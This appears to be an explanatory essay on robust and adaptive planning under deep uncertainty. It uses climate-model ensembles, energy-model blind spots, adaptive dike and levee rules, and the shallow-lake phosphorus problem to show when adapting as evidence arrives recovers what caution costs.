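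Hawkins and Sutton (2011) had applied the same kind of analysis to rain and snow in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*. Using single runs of the CMIP5 or CMIP6 models, Lehner and colleagues attributed 59% of the uncertainty in local precipitation forecasts for the fourth decade to differences between models. The share was 34% when they used seven models with 16 to 100 runs each. The extra computing showed that more of the uncertainty was natural, but it didn't make rainfall more predictable. For winter precipitation near Seattle, natural variability still accounts for over 70% of the uncertainty at the end of the century. A planner there would gain more by preparing for both wet and dry decades than by waiting for better models.

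*The value of initial condition large ensembles to robust adaptation decision-making* (Mankin, Lehner and colleagues, 2020) recommends such large sets of runs for decisions under deep uncertainty, but acknowledges that they require a lot of computing and can be biased. Estimates of natural variability also differ between models. In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, natural variability accounts for about 40% to 80% of the uncertainty about summer rain in the first half of the century, depending on the model.

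Future emissions depend on what people decide to do. The emissions scenarios have no probabilities attached, so their average is not a forecast, and running a climate model more times can't show which scenario people will follow. Governments can reduce this part of the uncertainty by committing to a policy and keeping to it.

None of these shares measures how much a planner loses. Suppose the chance of a large rise in sea level could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, and the city builds the high levee. If better models narrowed the range to between 0.25 and 0.5, the city would build the same levee and save nothing. If they narrowed it to between 0.05 and 0.15, the city would switch to the low levee and save between 10 and 30 on average.

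### What every model leaves out

Climate scientists can see where their models disagree, but they can't measure an error that all the models share. For instance, Nabergall and colleagues acknowledge that climate models may lack processes that only start to matter at higher temperatures. Running the models more often would not add those missing processes.

Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness in the models that governments use to plan power grids and cut emissions (*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*). At the turn of the century, these models' projections largely left out solar power, which is now central to energy planning. Elder and colleagues argue that the most influential uncertainties may lie outside a model's scope, and that testing hundreds of scenarios can give a false impression of having covered everything.

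They also show why a central forecast becomes less useful as a system gets more complicated. With 15 independent, normally distributed uncertain factors, there is about an even chance that at least one will fall more than two standard deviations from its expected value. With 250 factors, there is about the same chance that at least one will be more than three standard deviations away. Some surprise is therefore normal, even though any particular one is unlikely. Leaving factors out of the model makes it run faster, but those factors still affect the real system.

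Solar power is a mixed example, however. People knew about solar panels in 2000 but mistakenly expected them to stay expensive. An analyst trying a much wider range of costs could have found that cheap panels would change the best plan, without knowing whether they would become cheap. A planner with more computing power could often avoid this kind of oversight. The same method would not work for a process that nobody has thought of, because the model would contain no number to vary.

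Elder and colleagues recommend using models to find explanations that people can test in other ways. Suppose a simulated grid gets 20% to 50% more wind power when the government covers some of the investors' risk. They would ask why this happens rather than present the figure as a forecast. The reason might be that lower risk reduces interest rates, which matters a lot for wind farms because most of their cost is upfront. Economists can check that explanation against real loans, even if the model is wrong about much else.

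A superintelligence could also propose models that no person has considered, as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does in principle. But considering more models can make a robust strategy more expensive. If a new ice-sheet model fitted all the existing data and made a rise of three metres plausible, a cautious city would have to consider a much taller levee, at least until a measurement ruled the model out.

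## How much can a strategy recover by adapting as it learns?

A city that can change its plan later doesn't have to pay at the start for protection against every future that a plausible model allows. An adaptive strategy is a rule that sets later actions according to what people observe. The planner chooses a first action, signs to monitor, and triggers, which are the readings that set off the next action. For the levee that crews can raise, the city builds it low at first, monitors the sea level, and starts raising the levee when the sea reaches the trigger level.

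The city can set its trigger to act before a large rise is certain. Raising the levee costs 55 and prevents flood damage of 200 if the rise is large. At the last moment when raising it would still help, the city should go ahead if the chance of a large rise is above 27.5% (55/200). If that chance was 10% to begin with, the city needs only evidence that is 3.4 times as likely to appear before a large rise as before a small one.

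To come close to the perfect-foresight result, such a strategy only has to tell apart, in time, the futures that call for different actions.

### A dike that follows the water

*Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies* (Garner and Keller, 2017) measures how much an adaptive rule can save in a model of a Dutch dike over 300 years. The rule compares the dike's height with the highest water level of the year. If the gap is smaller than a safety buffer, crews restore the buffer and add some extra height so that they don't have to return the next year. Suppose the dike is 40 cm high, the water reaches 30 cm, the buffer is 15 cm and the extra height is 10 cm. The 10 cm gap is 5 cm short of the buffer, so crews raise the dike by 5 cm plus the extra 10 cm, to 55 cm.

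The buffer and the extra height both depend on how fast and how erratically the water has risen over the past 30 years. Ten parameters describe this dependence, and an evolutionary search tunes them, as in the reservoir studies. For comparison, Garner and Keller also searched for the best fixed schedule, which sets in advance how much to build in each of the 300 years. Both searches tried up to 10 million candidates and tested each on 100,000 futures, for up to a trillion simulated histories per search.

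The cheapest adaptive rule cost €236 million on average, including flood damage, compared with €972 million for the cheapest fixed schedule. The fixed schedule has to build for the most extreme futures in every case, while the adaptive rule builds less often and in smaller steps when the water stays low.

Part of the rule's advantage over the fixed schedule is probably search error. By the time the first search for a fixed schedule found any acceptable plan, the search for a rule had covered over 98% of the best known trade-offs. Garner and Keller suspect that many of the fixed-schedule searches had not converged when they ended, so more computing might have made the fixed schedule look considerably better. The study doesn't compare either plan with perfect foresight, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap the rule closed.

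The fixed schedule was cheaper than the rule in about 1% of futures, usually ones in which the water rose abruptly from one year to the next because of a storm surge or a sudden acceleration in sea-level rise. In the model, crews finish raising the dike in the year the rule calls for it, but Garner and Keller point out that in practice it often takes years to reach a decision and years more to build.

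### A lake that may not recover

Researchers often test adaptive strategies on a model of a shallow lake beside a town. The town benefits from activities that release phosphorus into the lake, but too much phosphorus feeds algae and turns the water cloudy. Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, use the equation

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ − bXₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q) + aₜ,

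where Xₜ is the phosphorus in the lake in year t and aₜ is the amount the town adds. The lake loses a share b of its phosphorus each year, and some returns from the sediment at the bottom. The number q controls how sharply this return increases as the lake gets more polluted.

With b = 0.42 and q = 2, the lake has a threshold at about X = 0.54. If the town stops polluting while X is below the threshold, the lake loses more phosphorus than the sediment returns, so it clears. Above the threshold, the sediment returns more than the lake loses, so phosphorus climbs to about 1.84 and stays there, even if the town never pollutes again.

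Suppose the town knows that q is 2 but not whether b is 0.42 or 0.62. The lake can take at most 0.046 of phosphorus a year without turning cloudy if b is 0.42, and 0.111 if b is 0.62. A fixed schedule that is safe in both cases has to stay at 0.046. If the town instead added 0.111 a year and b was 0.42, the phosphorus would start at X = 0.05 and pass the threshold in the seventh year.

An adaptive rule could target a phosphorus level of 0.23, allowing more pollution when the lake is below that level and less when it is above. The table shows how much pollution the town could release each year once the lake settles, ignoring random variation and measurement error.

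| Plan | Sensitive lake (b = 0.42) | Resilient lake (b = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| The best constant amount if b is known | 0.046 | 0.111 |
| Fixed schedule that is safe for both lakes | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Rule that keeps phosphorus at 0.23 | 0.046 | 0.092 |

In the resilient lake, the rule allows 83% of the best possible amount, compared with 42% for the fixed schedule. The town never has to work out which lake it has, but the rule depends on which lakes the town considered. If b were 0.2, the threshold would be at about 0.21, and a town aiming for 0.23 would push the lake past it.

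In *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management*, Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017) made the same comparison with several conflicting objectives and many uncertain properties of the lake. Rules that respond to the lake's state gave better and more robust trade-offs than fixed schedules, and they took far less computation to find. A schedule needs a separate number for every year, whereas a rule can use the same few parameters throughout. So a planner can get much of the benefit of adapting without massive computation.

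Adaptive rules did not always recover the performance lost to caution. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, tested fixed schedules, rules that the town applies every ten years and rules that it applies every year. The adaptive rules were more robust, but they gave up no less performance in a single reference future to do well in many others. One likely reason is that a rule designed for many futures has to be cautious until there is evidence of which one is coming.

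### When the first step is too large

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) used a simpler lake model to compare robust strategies with the precautionary principle and with a strategy that maximizes expected utility. Lempert and Collins defined a robust strategy in three ways: as one that gives up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, one that performs acceptably across many futures, and one that keeps options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has a rich enough set of options.

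*Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for the university course ENGS 199.20, rebuilds the model with specific numbers. Each year the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and receives about 0.1 from nature, plus whatever the town releases. Once the phosphorus passes a threshold, the sediment adds another 0.25 a year. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it releases and loses 10 for every year the lake is cloudy. The town knows only that the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, and its best estimate is 0.8.

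Every strategy in the exercise is adaptive. It sets the first year's pollution, the largest yearly increase and a safety margin. The town then works towards a target of

0.8 × estimated threshold − 0.1 − 0.04 × safety margin,

and revises the target as its estimate changes. Strategy A, which is optimal if the town trusts its best estimate, starts at 0.31 and can increase by 0.027 a year. Its safety margin is 2.8, so at an estimate of 0.8 its target is about 0.43. Strategy G starts at 0.01, increases by at most 0.01 a year and has a safety margin of 5.8.

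The table gives the total value of each strategy over a century, discounted at 3% a year. The last row follows from the model's assumptions, since a town that releases nothing gains nothing and runs almost no risk.

| Strategy | Threshold is 0.3 | Threshold is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A (optimal for the best estimate) | −310.8 | 15.2 |
| G (cautious) | −17.4 | 7.3 |
| No pollution at all | 0 | 0 |

Strategy A fails badly at a threshold of 0.3 even though it adapts. The lake starts at 0.125, and the first year's pollution takes it to about 0.435, so it is over the threshold before the town has anything to learn from. Even if the town then stops all pollution, the lake averages about 0.44, which is too high for it to recover. If the threshold were 0.5 or more, the lake would clear after the town stopped polluting.

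If the town considers only A and G, and only these two thresholds, A has the smaller expected regret only when the odds in favour of the higher threshold exceed about 37 to 1. The choice again depends on the list of options. Compared with A alone, G has a regret of at most 8, within the limit of 12 that Lempert and Collins used for an acceptable strategy. But a ban on pollution would beat G by 17 if the threshold were 0.3, so adding the ban to the list would put G over the limit too.

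These figures are only a rough guide to the original study. The instructor could not fully reproduce its results, changed how the town learns, and had to estimate G's settings from a graph.

### Learning near the edge

The town in Lempert and Collins's model also learns very little about the pollution threshold while its lake is safe. The typical error in measuring the threshold is 0.05 when the lake is at the threshold, 2.7 times as large at a distance of 0.1, and 55 times as large at a distance of 0.2. A town that bans pollution protects its lake but may never find out how much the lake could have taken.

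Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested four statistical methods for learning about a lake from yearly measurements. All four started by guessing that b was 0.62 and q was 4, with wide uncertainty, but the true values were 0.42 and 2. A lake with the guessed values could take about 0.26 of phosphorus a year, more than five times what the real one could, and would always recover once the pollution stopped.

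In one test, the town kept its pollution low enough for the lake to stay clear. After 100 years of measurements, none of the methods had found the true values of b and q, because many combinations fitted the data about equally well. This did no harm, since the methods still correctly predicted that the lake would stay clear.

In the other test, the town increased its pollution every 20 years, and in year 45 the lake reached the point where even stopping all pollution could not save it. The measurements became much more informative as the lake approached this point. Two methods gave a weak but correct warning from early on. A third, Markov chain Monte Carlo, at first lowered its estimate of the danger and raised it sharply only in the third decade. Using more samples made this method's estimates less scattered but did not remove the bias.

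A town with these methods could still have acted in time, because the warnings were fairly strong about 15 years before the point of no return. But Singh and colleagues gave the methods the right equation and left out random changes in the lake itself. They expect learning to be harder in real systems.

The consequences can be much worse if the equation is wrong. In a 2003 paper by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock, listed on the web page *The Lake Problem*, managers who maximize expected utility cause the lake to collapse periodically. Singh and colleagues explain that the simulated managers shifted their confidence back and forth between two wrong models. The managers kept adapting to what they observed, but they could not adopt a model they had never considered.

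Other researchers look for warning signs that don't depend on a particular model. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, sediment from one lake shows that the lake switched back and forth between clear and cloudy for years before it turned cloudy for good. In an experiment on a lake in Wisconsin, ecologists gradually added predatory fish until the food web changed abruptly. Before the change, their measurements began to vary more, and each became more similar to the one before it. Singh and colleagues caution that no single sign has proved reliable everywhere, and that detecting one usually takes a long series of measurements.

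A computer can also help choose the signs. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) describes a method for Lake Como that searches for useful forecasts and the dam's operating rule together, instead of choosing the forecasts first. The forecasts range from a few days to a season ahead.

### Changing course on climate policy

Adaptive strategies have been part of research on robust decisions almost from the start. In *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits*, Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes (1996) compared three climate policies across a wide range of simulated futures, including some with abrupt climate change and some with breakthroughs that made cutting emissions much cheaper. The first policy did little, based on an estimate that climate change would cause little damage. The second stabilized emissions, based on an estimate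 that the damage would be serious. The third was a simple adaptive strategy that could change course in response to observations of the climate and the economy.

Each best-estimate policy did well when its estimate was right but could fail severely when it was wrong. The adaptive strategy avoided the severe failures. Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes did not find this surprising, since the other two policies could not be corrected. A real government that started with a best-estimate policy would probably change it eventually, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of planning to adapt. Planning ahead still helps if it speeds up the correction or keeps the first step small enough to correct.

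Planning to learn is not a reason to delay action. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) added a climate threshold and learning to a standard model of the climate and the economy. The more robust strategies cut near-term emissions more than the strategy that maximized expected utility. Better information was also worth more to a planner who used the robust criteria.

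### A warning that comes too late

The levee that crews can raise nearly matches perfect foresight if the warning always comes in time. Now suppose it comes in time with probability r. If the sea rises a lot, the city pays 115 after a timely warning and 260 after a late one. At a 0.1 chance of a large rise, the average cost is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (115r + 260(1 − r)) = 80 − 14.5r.

| Probability of a timely warning (r) | Average cost at a 0.1 chance of a large rise | Average regret if the sea rises a lot |
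|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 67.0 | 29.5 |
| 0.5 | 72.8 | 87.5 |
| 0 | 80 | 160 |

When r is zero, the city has an ordinary low levee, with a largest regret of 160. The high levee, with a largest regret of 40, is again the minimax-regret choice. A planner who averages over timely and late warnings, as in the table, would switch to the high levee when r falls below about 0.83. A planner who treats a late warning as a separate future would choose the high levee whenever a late warning is possible, because the regret in that future is 160 however unlikely it is.

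Which levee costs less also depends on the true chance of a large rise. If that chance is 0.1, the levee that crews can raise costs less on average than the high levee, even if no warning ever comes in time. If it is 0.4, the levee that crews can raise costs less on average only if r is above 0.69.

False alarms also reduce the benefit. Every time the city raises the levee before a small rise, it wastes 55. If the chance of a large rise is 0.1, a trigger that never misses but gives a false alarm in 30% of the small-rise futures brings the average cost to 80.4, slightly more than building the low levee and never raising it. A more sensitive trigger gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, and a computer can find the best balance by testing many settings on simulated sea levels.

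More computation can't make new observations arrive sooner. Suppose the sea near a city will rise by either 4 or 10 millimetres a year, and random variation shifts each yearly reading by about 30 millimetres. Even with the best possible straight-line fit, the city needs 17 years of readings to tell the two rates apart with about a 2% chance of error, however fast its computer is. A computer might well find a way to halve the random variation, for instance by correcting for measured winds and currents, and the city would then need 11 years of readings.

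Construction adds to the delay. If crews need ten years to raise the levee, the city is protected after 27 years with the original readings and after 21 with the better ones. At Hoa Binh, the operators needed four days to lower the reservoir, so they could not have made full use of even a perfect three-day forecast. Faster construction can therefore help as much as a better sensor.

Keeping an option open usually has a downside too. The levee may need wider foundations so that crews can raise it later, and the city has to leave the land beside it empty. If the chance of a large rise is 0.1, the option is worth 14.5r compared with an ordinary low levee. If the foundations cost an extra 5, they are worth building on average only if r is above about a third. In the lake exercise, strategy G's caution leaves the town 8 worse off if the threshold turns out to be high.

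Waiting keeps an option open only while the harm is still avoidable. A city can't recover the money it spends on building a high levee too early, but delay can also do permanent damage, such as when a town pollutes its lake for too long. If a flood could come in year 20, the city would be a year too late even with the better readings. It would have to begin raising the levee sooner, on weaker evidence, or build it high from the start.
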